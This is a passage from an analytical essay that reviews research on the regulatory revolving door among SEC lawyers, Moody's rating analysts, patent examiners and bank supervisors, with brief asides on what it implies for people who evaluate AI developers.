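deHaan and colleagues had three answers. They controlled for law school and experience. They pointed out that if ability explained everything, all the lawyers who left for law firms should have looked tough, whereas only those who joined specialist firms clearly did. And they estimated each lawyer's probability of leaving the SEC from his background, cases and location, then added that estimate to the controls. The results for specialist firms shifted by less than 15%.

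None of this rules out selection. A firm that specialises in SEC cases is probably better than other firms at recognising a good SEC lawyer, and a good SEC lawyer has more reason to go there. We would then expect the best of the departing lawyers to be at specialist firms, which is the pattern in the data. The estimated probability of leaving does little to rule this out, because it predicts whether a lawyer will leave for any job, not whether a specialist firm will hire them.

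The researchers also argued that the distinction may not matter for policy, since the SEC got aggressive work from these lawyers either way. But it does matter for predicting the effects of a ban on such moves. A ban would remove any incentive the moves give lawyers to work harder, and it would harm recruitment if able people join the SEC because they can leave later. If they would have joined and worked hard anyway, a ban might do little damage.

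In a later study, *SEC Enforcement Attorneys*, Pritchard and Choi (2017) used several measures of performance and found that attorneys who did well were more likely to leave and to become partners at law firms. Long-serving lawyers did worse than others. deHaan and colleagues, by contrast, had found that lawyers with above-average outcomes on every measure in their study were no more likely to leave. Cox and Thomas report that 48% of the attorneys who worked in SEC enforcement in 2004 were still at the agency in June 2016, and that those who had handled complex fraud cases were more likely to have left.

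Pritchard and Choi concluded that their evidence contradicts the "revolving door" hypothesis. The evidence does count against the idea that private firms mainly reward weak enforcement. But it is not a full retest, because they studied which lawyers moved and did not compare leavers' case outcomes. It also cannot separate harder work from selection.

Hayes (2015) made the harshest academic criticism of the study in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, published in the same issue of the journal. She called the study "interesting and creative" but thought its limitations "too great to allow for meaningful conclusions". She discussed the research design, including how the researchers measured revolving-door incentives and the quality of oversight.

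Both measurements have obvious problems. The study measures a lawyer's incentive by the job he eventually took, although he may have wanted a different job, or no other job until an offer arrived. It also treats every lawyer still at the SEC as unaffected. POGO noted that the person with the most disclosure filings in its database had spent 15 years at the SEC before leaving for a law firm. The study would have counted him as a non-revolver until the day he left. deHaan and colleagues use the same man to illustrate how they traced careers.

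The outcome measures are also only loosely related to good oversight. A large penalty may reflect a strong case, a rich defendant or a skilled lawyer. The SEC sometimes chooses not to seek damages because innocent shareholders would end up paying them, so low damages are not necessarily a sign of weakness, as the researchers acknowledge. The study is still decent evidence against the claim that lawyers bound for defence firms routinely go easy once a case is in court, but it is much weaker evidence that the prospect of those jobs made them tough.

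### Cases that nobody took to court

A lawyer could help a company more by dropping an investigation than by accepting a smaller penalty. The SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigates without charging, so deHaan and colleagues could not study those decisions. Suppose a lawyer is investigating ten companies. She drops the four that might be useful to her later and wins heavy penalties against the other six. Her court record will look tougher than that of a colleague who charged all ten and got average results.

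Most of the lawyers in the study probably could not have done this. They seem to have come mainly from the SEC's trial unit, which takes over after the agency decides to bring charges. The investigators who influence that decision are largely missing from the data. Choi and Pritchard noted in *Securities Law and Its Enforcers* (2018) that researchers had done little work on these attorneys' incentives.

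deHaan and colleagues tried an indirect test. When a scandal attracts heavy press coverage, the SEC has little choice but to act, so a lenient lawyer would have to show his leniency in the outcome. They therefore checked whether lawyers bound for specialist firms were less tough in the cases with the most coverage. Two of their three estimates pointed that way, but none was large enough to distinguish from chance. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the estimates were too imprecise to exclude a substantial effect.

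At least one troubling example comes from outside the courtroom. In May 2012, as Wyatt reported, the SEC barred a former investigator from representing clients before it for a year. It had found that after leaving the SEC he worked for Stanford Financial, a company he had investigated while there. Stanford Financial turned out to be running a $7 billion Ponzi scheme. One case cannot show how common such behaviour is, and studies of litigated cases would not help to measure it.

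Lawyers who later joined specialist firms also pursued smaller companies, typically less than half the size of those pursued by lawyers who stayed or left for other work. Chief executives of small companies are easier to charge, partly because they are more involved in the accounts, and POGO suggested that these lawyers might be building impressive records against weak opponents. The researchers controlled for company size, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show whether any lawyers avoided larger companies on purpose.

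The sample also leaves out most of the SEC's enforcement actions. Accounting cases made up about a third of them, and the study excludes administrative proceedings, where the SEC may treat large firms more gently. Cox and Thomas describe research by Stavros Gadinis on SEC actions against brokers and investment banks in 2007 and 2008. Defendants associated with big firms were more likely to get an administrative proceeding instead of a lawsuit, and received lighter penalties. Gadinis did not check whether former SEC staff had represented them, so the revolving door is only one possible explanation.

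### Former staff who ask for favours

Former SEC employees must file a disclosure statement if they represent someone before the agency within two years of leaving. From 2001 to 2010, 419 of them filed at least 1,949 statements, according to POGO, and one person filed 46. These figures understate how often former employees represent others before the agency, because they can stop filing after two years. Cox and Thomas report that among the 219 people who filed between 2006 and 2010, nearly 60% worked at the same law firm as another filer. One person filed within two days of leaving.

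The statements show that former staff often deal with their old agency, but not that anyone did them a favour. POGO's more worrying examples concern waivers. Large, established companies can sell new securities without a fresh SEC review. They normally lose this privilege if they settle fraud charges, but they can ask the SEC for a waiver to keep it. Former SEC staff requested at least 35 of the 64 such waivers that the agency posted from 2006 to 2012.

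The Swiss bank UBS received three waivers. The SEC brought fraud charges against UBS subsidiaries in 2008, 2011 and 2012, and each time the subsidiaries settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing. A former SEC associate director won the first two waivers for the parent company, arguing both times that the group had a strong record of obeying securities law. A former deputy director of enforcement obtained the third.

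Without a list of refused requests, we can't tell whether former SEC lawyers' 55% share of the successful waiver requests reflects special influence. If they also made 55% of all requests, it would not. POGO accepts that lawyers who aren't former officials can win waivers too. It worries that officials who expect to request waivers one day may prefer an agency that grants them freely to anyone. That could affect everyone at the SEC, including people who never leave, so comparing leavers with stayers would not detect it.

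### The officials who choose the priorities

Trial lawyers may have too little influence over cases for their job hopes to matter much. Khuzami cited the study's 2012 draft in the SEC's defence, but he also wrote that teams make enforcement recommendations and several levels of staff review them. As POGO observed, this undermines the study he was praising, since one lawyer's incentives could then not change an outcome in either direction. deHaan and colleagues replied that if trial lawyers have no influence over outcomes, there is no reason to worry about where they work next.

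Cox and Thomas think that teamwork and repeated review make it hard for ordinary SEC staff, such as trial lawyers, to trade leniency for jobs. They see a greater risk in the directors of the SEC's divisions, who decide what the staff will work on. Until the early 1980s the SEC promoted nearly all of these directors from within, apart from its general counsel. From the late 1990s it increasingly recruited them from the private sector, and they could expect to return there.

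James Kidney, who joined the SEC in 1986, complained about senior officials when he retired. *Retiring SEC Lawyer* (Project On Government Oversight) quotes him as saying that the agency "polices the broken windows on the street level" and rarely reaches "the penthouse floors". He thought his superiors cared more about their corporate careers than about policing companies aggressively. This is one man's opinion, and he may have had other grievances. But a director can steer staff away from large banks without softening any case, and his trial lawyers could still have excellent records in court.

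## Credit-rating analysts hired by the firms they rated

The SEC study could not show how people treat the organisation that later hires them. Credit-rating analysts provide better evidence. They work for agencies such as Moody's, which publish opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Some leave to work for a company or bank whose debt they have rated. Because the ratings are public, researchers can compare each one with other agencies' ratings of the same borrower, or with what later happened to the debt.

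### How much one analyst can change

Moody's ratings run from Aaa, the safest, down to C in 21 steps called notches, so a move from A3 to A2 is one notch up. In a 2017 draft of *The Job Rating Game*, Elisabeth Kempf, a finance economist at the University of Chicago, described how the agency decides on a rating. A lead analyst meets the customer, studies the information and proposes a rating to a committee. The committee makes the decision, but the lead analyst helps pick its members and argues for the proposal.

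One analyst can therefore influence a rating without controlling it. Earlier research that Kempf cites attributed 30% of the variation in ratings of the same company to the individual analysts. Other work found that one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities built from pools of other debts, often departed from its main model. An analyst who wanted to help a company would have had room to rate it at least a notch or two higher.

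### Higher ratings for a future employer

In *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. They used disclosures of these moves, which the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires along with a look-back review of the analyst's ratings.

A high rating for a future employer might be deserved. The researchers therefore compared the analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same company and looked at how the gap changed before the analyst left. Suppose Moody's and a second agency both rate a company A3. If both raise it to A2 in the Moody's analyst's last year, the company has probably become safer. If only Moody's raises it, the new one-notch gap suggests that the analyst has become more generous.

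The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings by an average of 0.18 to 0.23 notches, according to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The bias appeared in the last few quarters before the move. Agencies assign whole notches, so an average of 0.2 could mean that one rating in five was a notch too high and the rest were unaffected. The effect is small for most borrowers, but it could matter a lot to a company one notch below investment grade, because many funds buy only investment-grade bonds.

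This design addresses several innocent explanations for the inflated ratings. The same analysts do not seem to have inflated other companies' ratings, which suggests they were not just generous raters. It is also unlikely that they rated their future employers higher because they knew them better than rival agencies did. Better knowledge should have made their ratings more informative, but market-based measures of the companies' credit quality indicated that the ratings became less informative.

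The analysts may still have believed what they wrote. Someone who imagines working at a company, or interviews with its managers, may come to like it. In later research with Ryan Israelsen, both Cornaggias similarly found that analysts gave public borrowers in their home states higher ratings than other analysts did, and that those who had moved away were more lenient than those who still lived there. Kimberly Cornaggia told Chicago Booth that people who leave a place tend to remember the happy things about it.

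The company may also have chosen analysts who already admired it. Ben Lourie, who studied equity analysts, observed that a company knows what an analyst thinks of it and has little reason to hire a critic. The analysts he studied gave their future employers more favourable forecasts and recommendations in their last year before being hired, and they downgraded competitors. Lourie regarded this as evidence of capture, but did not call it an exchange of favours.

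An inflated rating misleads investors whether or not the analyst meant to inflate it, but the motive matters for prevention. A rule against discussing jobs during a rating might stop analysts from trading high ratings for job offers without reducing the bias of those who simply like the firm.

The true effect could also be larger than 0.2 notches. If analysts at the rival agencies hoped to join the same company, their ratings would be inflated too, and the gap between the agencies would be smaller than the actual inflation.

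### Accurate analysts and investment banks

Kempf studied securitised finance, in which a bank pools mortgages, car loans or credit-card debts and sells investors separately rated slices of the repayments. The investment bank that arranges the sale, called the underwriter, wants high ratings because they make the slices easier to sell, and it can also offer a rating analyst a job. Former rating-agency workers told the New York Times that at the height of the mortgage boom, companies such as Goldman Sachs were offering people like them million-dollar pay packages.

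She linked 245 analysts at Moody's to 24,406 securities issued between 2000 and 2009, using the names in the agency's press releases and the analysts' LinkedIn profiles. Sixty-six of them went straight to a leading investment bank and 94 took other jobs. The remaining 85 were still at Moody's at the end of 2015.

Kempf measured accuracy by comparing each initial rating with the rating three years later. A separate team at Moody's makes the later adjustments, so an analyst could not easily protect her own record. The average adjustment was 2.69 notches. Moody's eventually cut far more ratings in this market than it raised, so the accurate analysts were mostly those who had been less generous.

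Banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts. Kempf's summary of the published study for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance compares analysts who rated similar products at the same time. Those who were one standard deviation more accurate were 5.5 percentage points more likely to join a leading bank. The average chance of joining one by the end of the next half-year was about 7%, so this is a 78% increase.

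The 78% figure compares analysts whose accuracy differed greatly. One standard deviation was nearly five notches, and at least half of the records in the 2017 draft showed no adjustment. A more ordinary comparison is between an analyst with no errors and one whose ratings were wrong by 2.19 notches, which was worse than three quarters of the records. On Kempf's estimate, that difference would change the chance of a bank job by about 2.4 percentage points. That is still about a third of the average chance, so accuracy seems to have helped.

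The result also held when Kempf measured errors by investors' losses over five years, which Moody's staff could not influence. For losses over three years, the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from chance.

The banks made their offers before these corrections and losses occurred. Kempf suggests that bankers could recognise good analysts by their preparation and the quality of their questions, or by asking people who had worked with them. If so, an employer can sometimes reward accuracy years before anyone knows which ratings were right.

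Everyone in the sample worked for Moody's, which was paid by the issuers of the securities. If all its analysts were too generous, to keep customers or because they all hoped for a bank job, comparing them with one another would not reveal it. Kempf concluded that conflicts of interest among individual analysts were probably not a main cause of the bad ratings before the financial crisis. Her evidence on differences between analysts supports this conclusion, but it can't show whether habits they shared were a main cause.

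### When more bank jobs appeared

The accurate analysts might have been just as accurate without the prospect of a bank job. The SEC study could not rule out this kind of selection. Kempf was better able to address it because each rating analyst produces many ratings, so she could compare the same analyst's work when a bank job was more likely and when it was less likely.

Her 2017 model describes what should happen. Unlike Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, it lets an analyst's work affect whether a bank hires her. She increases her effort, e, until

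C′(e) = p′(e) × ΔEU.

The left side is how much a little more effort burdens her. On the right, p′(e) is how much that effort raises her chance of a bank job, and ΔEU is how much better off the job would make her over her lifetime. If the job is worth $1 million to her and an extra hour of work each week raises her chance by half a percentage point, the extra work is worth $5,000 to her.

In this model, effort most improves an analyst's chance of getting a bank job when about half of analysts get one. Working harder is unlikely to be enough when banks hire almost nobody, and it is unnecessary when they hire almost everybody. About 7% of Moody's analysts got bank jobs each half-year, so more hiring should have encouraged more effort. Skilled people are scarce in AI evaluation, so good candidates may already be so likely to get an offer that more hiring would reduce their effort.

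Kempf tested the prediction in 18 cases where a leading bank began to underwrite a type of security new to it. If a bank starts selling student-loan securities, for example, the analysts who rate student loans gain a possible employer, while those who rate car loans do not. The two groups were about equally accurate beforehand. In the half-year of the announcement and the next, the affected analysts' errors were 0.9 to 1.1 notches smaller. The improvement came mainly from analysts whose backgrounds made a move to banking more likely, such as those with little previous work experience.

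The published study used two other sources of variation: sudden changes in the demand for investment bankers, and departures among an analyst's contemporaries, who had started in the same year but rated different kinds of securities. These departures made the analyst's own move more likely without changing the securities she had to rate. By either method, a one-standard-deviation increase in the likelihood of a bank job improved accuracy by 38% to 44%.

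This is much better evidence for the human-capital hypothesis than the SEC study, because differences in talent can't explain why the same people improved when jobs became available. The improvement could still have other causes. A friend who has moved to a bank might explain to an analyst how its deals work, which would improve her ratings even if she didn't want to leave. A new underwriter might also bring deals that are easier to rate, although it is hard to see why that would mainly help the people most likely to move.

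Analysts who left for banks were no longer more accurate than other analysts in the ratings from 2010 to 2012, after Dodd-Frank and a public debate that made such moves less respectable. Kempf thinks these changes may have weakened their incentive to do good work. But she had only 80 records from those years, when banks issued few new securities, so the evidence is weak.

### The future employer's own deals

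Half of the 66 analysts who joined a leading bank had rated that bank's deals at some point, and 14 had done so in their last year at Moody's. Kempf tested whether banks rewarded favourable treatment. She counted an analyst as optimistic about a deal if Moody's rated it higher than its two main rivals, S&P and Fitch, did on average.

Optimism somewhat improved an analyst's chances of moving soon afterwards to the bank whose deal she had favoured, but not her chances with banks in general. A one-standard-deviation increase in general accuracy was associated with about four times as large an increase in her chances with the favoured bank as the same increase in optimism. Kempf concluded that even these banks cared mainly about accuracy. Neither estimate is very secure, because if accuracy and optimism had no effect, chance would produce estimates at least this far from zero about 7% to 9% of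 the time.

Kempf's 2015 draft, which used a slightly smaller group of analysts, measured how accurate the ratings were rather than whether banks rewarded them. Analysts who later joined investment banks were more accurate than their colleagues overall, but no more accurate on deals from the bank that eventually hired them. This means they treated that bank differently. They may have been doing it a favour, or they may have checked its deals less carefully because they trusted the people there.

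Kempf found the overall picture reassuring because the future employers' deals made up less than 7% of the securities these analysts rated, and the analysts were almost four times as likely to join a bank they had not rated in their last year as one they had. This argument is fair for the market as a whole, but less reassuring for investors who bought the future employers' securities. It also depends on analysts having many banks to join, and AI evaluators do not have as many developers to choose from.

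### How a good average can hide a favour

Suppose an agency's analysts rate a typical security 2.7 notches too high, and never rate one too low. One of them hopes to get a job at a bank and works harder than her colleagues to earn a reputation. She rates 100 securities, including seven from that bank, and she rates those seven generously.

| Securities | Number | Her average error, in notches | Her colleagues' average error |
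|---|---|---|---|
| From other banks | 93 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| From the bank she hopes to join | 7 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| All | 100 | 2.27 | 2.7 |

The analyst's overall error is (93 × 2.2 + 7 × 3.2) / 100 = 2.27 notches, which is clearly better than her colleagues' error, so a manager who checked only her overall record would probably promote her. Yet she is a full notch more generous to the bank she hopes to join than to the others, and half a notch less accurate about it than her colleagues are. Her average error would rise to theirs only if her error on that bank's seven securities reached about 9.3 notches, roughly the distance from Aaa to the lowest investment-grade rating.

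Kempf thinks this helps explain why research on revolving doors has reached different conclusions. The SEC study followed lawyers to firms they had never faced in court, whereas Cornaggia and colleagues looked at how analysts treated the companies that hired them. The same person could show both the toughness found in one study and the leniency found in the other, because she has one reason to impress every possible employer with her skill and a separate reason to please the one she expects to join.

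Kempf therefore expects that banning analysts from joining organisations whose securities they recently rated would reduce their effort less than banning them from joining any investment bank.

### What people take with them

Analysts can also affect ratings after they leave. In *Revolving Rating Analysts and Ratings of Mortgage-Backed and Asset-Backed Securities*, Jiang, Wang and Wang (2018) studied issuers of these securities that employed former rating analysts. They used LinkedIn to find the analysts (391 in an earlier version of the study). They measured how many notches each security's rating had fallen by February 2013. A larger fall than for similarly rated securities suggested that the original rating had been too high.

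The more former analysts an issuer employed, the further its ratings fell. In one set of estimates, covering 52,672 top-rated slices and 30,409 lower-rated ones, employing one former analyst instead of none was associated with an extra fall of about 0.8 notches in both groups. Each additional analyst was associated with a smaller further fall. The 0.8 figure is not comparable with the 0.2 notches that Cornaggia and colleagues found, because Jiang and colleagues counted downgrades over a period that included the financial crisis, when many securities fell a long way.

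The association was stronger for complex deals and for issuers whose hires had been more senior at the rating agency. Investors in top-rated securities did not recognize that the ratings were inflated.

Jiang and colleagues controlled for each issuer's permanent characteristics, so issuers that were always careless can't explain the result. The result also held after they controlled for the issuer's size and the quality of the underlying loans. But an issuer might have hired former analysts just as it moved into riskier business, and these controls may not capture that change. No public record shows who designed which deal, so the researchers could not check whether the former analysts had worked on the securities whose ratings fell furthest.

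Their study is not evidence that anyone was lenient before leaving. A more likely explanation is that the former analysts knew how to design a deal that would get a better rating than it deserved, although friends at the agency may also have helped. If banks hire the most accurate analysts, they are probably also hiring the people who best understand the agency's weaknesses. The prospect of a bank job could then improve an analyst's ratings while she is at the agency, but her move to the bank could make the agency easier to fool. None of the three studies measures the net effect.

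Hiring can also bring knowledge from the banks to the rating agencies. Kempf identified 53 Moody's analysts who had worked for investment banks, 22 of whom rated a former employer's deals. These analysts were about as accurate as their colleagues overall, but their errors were about 18% smaller on deals from their former employers. They were also slightly more optimistic about those deals than rival agencies, though this did not seem to make their ratings less accurate. This modestly supports letting former developer staff evaluate their old companies, at least if they have sold their shares.

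## Patent examiners and bank supervisors

Research on patent examiners at the United States Patent and Trademark Office has produced some of the clearest evidence that people go easy on the firms that later hire them. A rating analyst who seems generous to her future employer may just have worked on its better deals. Chance largely decides which patent examiner judges which application, which comes close to ruling out a similar explanation for examiners. Bank supervisors also judge firms on the public's behalf and often leave for the private sector, but most of the research on them suggests the opposite.

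### How an application reaches an examiner

A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to stop others from making or using an invention. The core of an application is a list of claims, which define what the patent would cover. The patent office sorts applications by technology and sends each one to a specialised group of examiners called an art unit. For example, one unit handles only the mechanical parts of disk drives. Within each unit, the office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random.

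The examiner usually rejects some or all of the claims at first. The applicant then narrows them and tries again, paying more fees each time. Nearly any application can end in a patent if the applicant narrows the claims far enough, so applicants who give up usually do so because the examiner insisted on claims too narrow to be worth having. A supervisor has to approve the decision but rarely has time to check it, so even junior examiners have a lot of discretion.

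Most inventors hire a law firm to write the application and argue with the examiner. These firms like to recruit examiners, and some advertise how many they employ. After two years, an examiner typically earns about $75,000 to $104,000, while one with a law degree can start at a law firm on up to $160,000. The examiner also knows which firm she is dealing with. The cover sheet on the patent office's letters shows her name and the law firm's, but not the company behind the invention. When the office rejected claims in Google's 1998 application for PageRank, its method of ranking web pages, it addressed the cover sheet to the law firm Harrity & Snyder.

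### More patents for the firms that hired them

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links just over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them. It then uses the official register of patent practitioners to identify which examiners left for which firms. Nearly all the examiners who left to practise joined law firms.

These examiners were 12.6% to 17.6% more likely to grant patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. Overall, 63% of applications succeeded. The lowest estimate comes from the strictest comparison, which accounts for how often each examiner granted patents in general and how often each firm's applications usually succeeded.

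In a hypothetical example of that comparison, Ann and Bob belong to the same art unit, and each receives 100 applications from firm X and 100 from firm Y. Ann later joins X, and Bob stays at the patent office.

| Examiner | Patents granted to X | Patents granted to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | 66 | 60 |
| Ann | 78 | 64 |

Bob's decisions suggest that X's applications are better than Y's by about 6 in every 100. Ann's decisions on Y suggest that she is more generous than Bob by about 4. We would therefore expect her to grant 60 + 6 + 4 = 70 of every 100 applications from X, but she grants 78. The extra 8 are specific to Ann and the firm that hired her.

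Comparing leavers with stayers would mix these three differences together. It could also add a fourth if Ann had picked X's easiest applications from the pile, but that is unlikely because applications are assigned almost at random. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research showing that examiners specialise in particular technologies but not in high-value or low-value applications.

An AI evaluation body could create similar evidence by randomly assigning evaluators to developers. But it would need far more assessments than any such body now produces, because a few dozen cases are too few to detect an effect of 8 percentage points.

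### Leniency towards firms that might have hired them

An examiner who wants to live in Chicago can't be sure which Chicago firm will have a vacancy, so she has a reason to please several. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this by excluding the firm that hired each examiner and looking at its neighbours. In the strictest comparison, examiners' grant rate was 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. They were also somewhat more generous to firms elsewhere in the same city.

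Having many possible employers did not make these examiners impartial, because each firm also wanted its own patent applications granted.

Examiners' extra generosity to future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong growth in private employment, compared with 7.4 in years of weak growth. This suggests that the prospect of a job mattered, because an examiner's personal liking for a firm should not rise and fall with the national job market.

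The other main doubt is whether examiners wanted the job before they approved the patents. An examiner might receive several excellent applications from one firm, approve them, and only then decide to apply there because the firm had impressed her. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at where examiners had gone to college, a choice made before they judged any applications. Examiners who left tended to join firms near their old colleges, and while still at the office they had granted more patents to firms in those areas. Examiners who stayed showed no such favouritism, which counts against loyalty to a home region as the explanation.

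### Weaker patents

Tabakovic and Wollmann reported that patents granted to examiners' future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents than others did. Those figures appear to be differences in logarithms, which would correspond to reductions of about 19% to 24%. Citations are a rough but common measure of patent quality, and the future employers' patents should have been at least as good as others if their applications had deserved their higher success rate.

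The patents were also broader. Examination usually adds about 65 words to the shortest independent claim, and extra words generally narrow what a claim covers. Examiners added about a fifth fewer words for firms that later hired them. This result is less reliable than the others because the data on claims contain many transcription errors.

More surprisingly, the patents that departing examiners granted across all applicants received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. These examiners seem to have been better than average at the job overall, but worse than average when a future employer was involved. Kempf found a similar pattern among Moody's employees who later became bankers. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not recommend banning such moves, partly because the departing examiners did good work overall.

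They also doubt that examiners and law firms made explicit deals. An examiner may simply avoid annoying a firm she is about to ask for a job.

### 34,000 careers in bank supervision

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tracked job moves rather than decisions. They collected 35,604 profiles from a professional networking site, belonging to 34,064 people who had worked for the Federal Reserve, another federal bank regulator or a state regulator. They used these people's moves from 1988 to 2013 to test two accounts of the revolving door.

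On the "quid pro quo" account, which is the rent-seeking hypothesis applied to banking, supervisors are lenient in return for jobs. Lucca and colleagues argued that if this is right, fewer supervisors should leave for the private sector when enforcement is intense, because strict supervisors will have hurt their chances of being hired.

On the "regulatory schooling" account, supervisors learn rules that banks will later pay them to understand. If so, we would expect people to join regulators when rules and enforcement become more demanding, and to leave when their new knowledge is most valuable. This resembles the human-capital hypothesis, except that supervisors would have a reason to prefer complicated rules even where simple ones would work.

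Lucca and colleagues measured enforcement by counting severe public orders, such as those that force a bank to change its practices or take away its deposit insurance. On their estimates, an increase of about seven orders issued by an agency in a state in a given year was associated with a rise of about 0.3 percentage points in the share of people leaving for the private sector. Only about 3% of the sample left this way in a typical year, so the rise is roughly a tenth. Arrivals rose about six times as much as departures. Both results also held when the researchers compared different states and agencies in the same year, so the national economy can't explain them.

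These flows are weak evidence for the schooling account. A bank that has just received an order will recruit more people who know how to satisfy the regulator, whether its previous supervisors were strict or lenient. Exits could therefore rise with enforcement even if leniency helped people get hired.

Totals also can't be used to tell how individual supervisors behaved. Suppose an agency with 100 supervisors issues 5 orders in a quiet year and 30 in a crisis, while the number leaving for banks rises from 3 to 5. The five who left in the crisis might have been the strictest people in the agency, or they might have spared the five banks that hired them while their colleagues issued all 30 orders. The totals would be the same in both cases. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, calling their evidence "admittedly naïve" and saying that it can't rule out distortions at a finer level.

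The sample also includes anyone who listed a job at one of these institutions, and about 60% of the profiles came from the Federal Reserve, which employs many people who don't supervise banks.

The career data are better evidence of how hard it is to keep staff. Of the people who started at a regulator in 1988, about 88% stayed at least three years, compared with about 64% of those who started two decades later. People with postgraduate degrees left roughly two years sooner than others. Existing restrictions include a one-year ban on working for a bank one has supervised, and Lucca and colleagues worried that tightening them could make recruitment harder.

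### Two supervisors for the same bank

Banking has something like the patent office's assignment system. A 1994 law made federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months, so neither could choose to examine a bank when it looked healthy. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare how federal and state supervisors judged the same banks.

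Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks that federal supervisors had rated much more harshly than state supervisors did were more likely to get into serious trouble later. State supervisors were most lenient when the local economy was weak, which suggests that they were trying to protect jobs and lending. They also had less money and expertise. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the revolving door caused the leniency.

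This assignment rule removes the problem of easy and difficult cases, but it assigns agencies, not individual supervisors, to banks, so a few state supervisors might still have favoured banks they hoped to join. The study does show that supervisors can be lenient, with some harm to the public, for reasons that have little to do with their careers. According to Lucca and colleagues, a later version of the study also found that state regulators who gave harsher ratings left for the private sector more often.

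### After a bank hires a former regulator

In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied executives and directors of American financial firms from 2001 to 2015 and found that firms that hired former regulators took less risk. If the firms had made these hires to reward regulators or buy influence, they might have felt free to take more. Such hires are common. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that 31% of the 994 listed firms in its sample had at least one former regulator on the board or in senior management.

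In the quarter after a firm hired someone from a regulator, its firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level. Firms also borrowed less relative to their size, and some cut their dividends. The changes were mostly larger when recruits came from an agency that monitors banks' risks, such as the Federal Reserve, than when they came from one that polices markets, such as the SEC.

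Shive and Forster found no similar fall in risk when firms hired executives without regulatory experience, or people from agencies that did not regulate them. They concluded that firms often hire former regulators when they see a need to reduce risk, perhaps because the regulator has told them to. The new hire may not have caused the fall in risk, since a firm that has already decided to reduce it might do so whoever it hires.

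Some of the evidence is also compatible with influence. Share prices rose by an average of 0.6% on the day firms announced these hires, but investors may have valued either the recruit's expertise or his connections at the agency. Lower share price volatility could also mean that investors expected gentler treatment. The fall in borrowing is harder to explain as a result of influence, because a firm that expected protection would have less reason to cut its borrowing.

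Brezis and Cariolle give a less benign account of hiring by the 20 biggest diversified banks in the United States. They found that the top five were more likely to hire regulators with a lot of "bureaucratic capital". In their model, this capital gives some banks more influence and higher profits than others. A bank could hire a former official both to become safer and to gain an advantage over its competitors.

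A firm's conduct after hiring someone is weak evidence of how that person behaved beforehand. Shive and Forster looked for signs of favours and found little evidence that firms faced fewer enforcement actions or lower fines in the two years before or after a hire. But they could see only public enforcement, so they claimed only that any favours were not flagrant.

### Officials who turn down pay rises

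These studies can identify the revolving door only after somebody leaves. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) argue in *Closing the Revolving Door* that this makes the results ambiguous. Even the patent findings might mean that firms hire people who already favour them, although the evidence about colleges and the job market makes this less likely to be the full explanation.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked for officials who were keeping their options open for private jobs while still in government. Federal officials whose basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021, may not contact their old agency on anyone else's behalf for a year after they leave. An official who hopes for a private job therefore has a reason to stay just below the threshold. Using records of 22 million federal employees, the researchers found unusual clusters of salaries below it at 33 agencies. They estimated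 that 49% of the regulators in those agencies were responding to the rule, giving up about $6,400 each.

SEC salaries clustered below the line only after the agency lost its exemption from the rule in 2013. This is good evidence that officials think about outside jobs long before they leave. The officials in these clusters had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues, so they were not the agencies' weaker staff.

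Once the rule applied to the SEC, attorneys above the threshold increased their enforcement activity. Their outside job prospects had worsened, so Kalmenovitz and colleagues inferred that those prospects had previously made them lenient. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that SEC lawyers who later joined specialist defence firms got tougher outcomes.

But the two results may concern different parts of a lawyer's value. The rule bars a former official from contacting the SEC but lets her advise clients behind the scenes, so it mainly reduces the value of her contacts rather than her skill. If attorneys became stricter when their contacts lost value, the hope of being hired for contacts may encourage leniency even though the hope of being hired for skill encourages effort. The comparison is also imperfect because attorneys who most wanted private jobs could keep their pay below the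 rule's threshold, so those above it may have wanted such jobs less.

### What the employers wanted and what they could see

A patent law firm gains directly when an examiner approves its application, because the patent helps justify the firm's fee. The firm also wants to hire people who understand how examiners think. An examiner could appeal to the firm by doing careful work in general and being generous with the firm's own applications. The SEC's trial lawyers had no such opportunity, because none had faced a future employer in court.

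A bank under pressure from its regulator, by contrast, needs someone who can find its weaknesses and persuade the regulator that it has dealt with them. Someone with a history of overlooking weaknesses would be poorly qualified for that. But a bank hoping for a good rating next month would benefit from leniency as much as any patent applicant. Shive and Forster's results may therefore explain why banks hire former regulators without showing what banks want from their current examiners.

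The law firm also knows who was responsible for a favorable decision, because one examiner decides the application and her name is on the cover sheet. The firm's lawyers may even have argued with her by phone or in person. A bank usually knows who examined it, but an agency issues the bank's rating and any formal order, so the bank may find it harder to tell which supervisor softened the result. Supervisors therefore have less reason to expect a reward for leniency.

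Patent decisions are mostly public and carry the examiner's name, but bank ratings are confidential. To run the patent test on banks, researchers would need those ratings, matched to the individual supervisors responsible and to their later employers. None of these banking studies ran that test, so they do not contradict the patent result.

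## The PCAOB inspectors hired by KPMG

A firm that hires one of its inspectors also gains the inspector's knowledge of the next inspection. Between 2015 and 2017, senior people at the accounting firm KPMG used recruits from its regulator, the PCAOB, to find out which KPMG audits the regulator was about to inspect. The recruits could help with this whether they had been strict or lenient in their old jobs.

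### Why the sample has to stay secret

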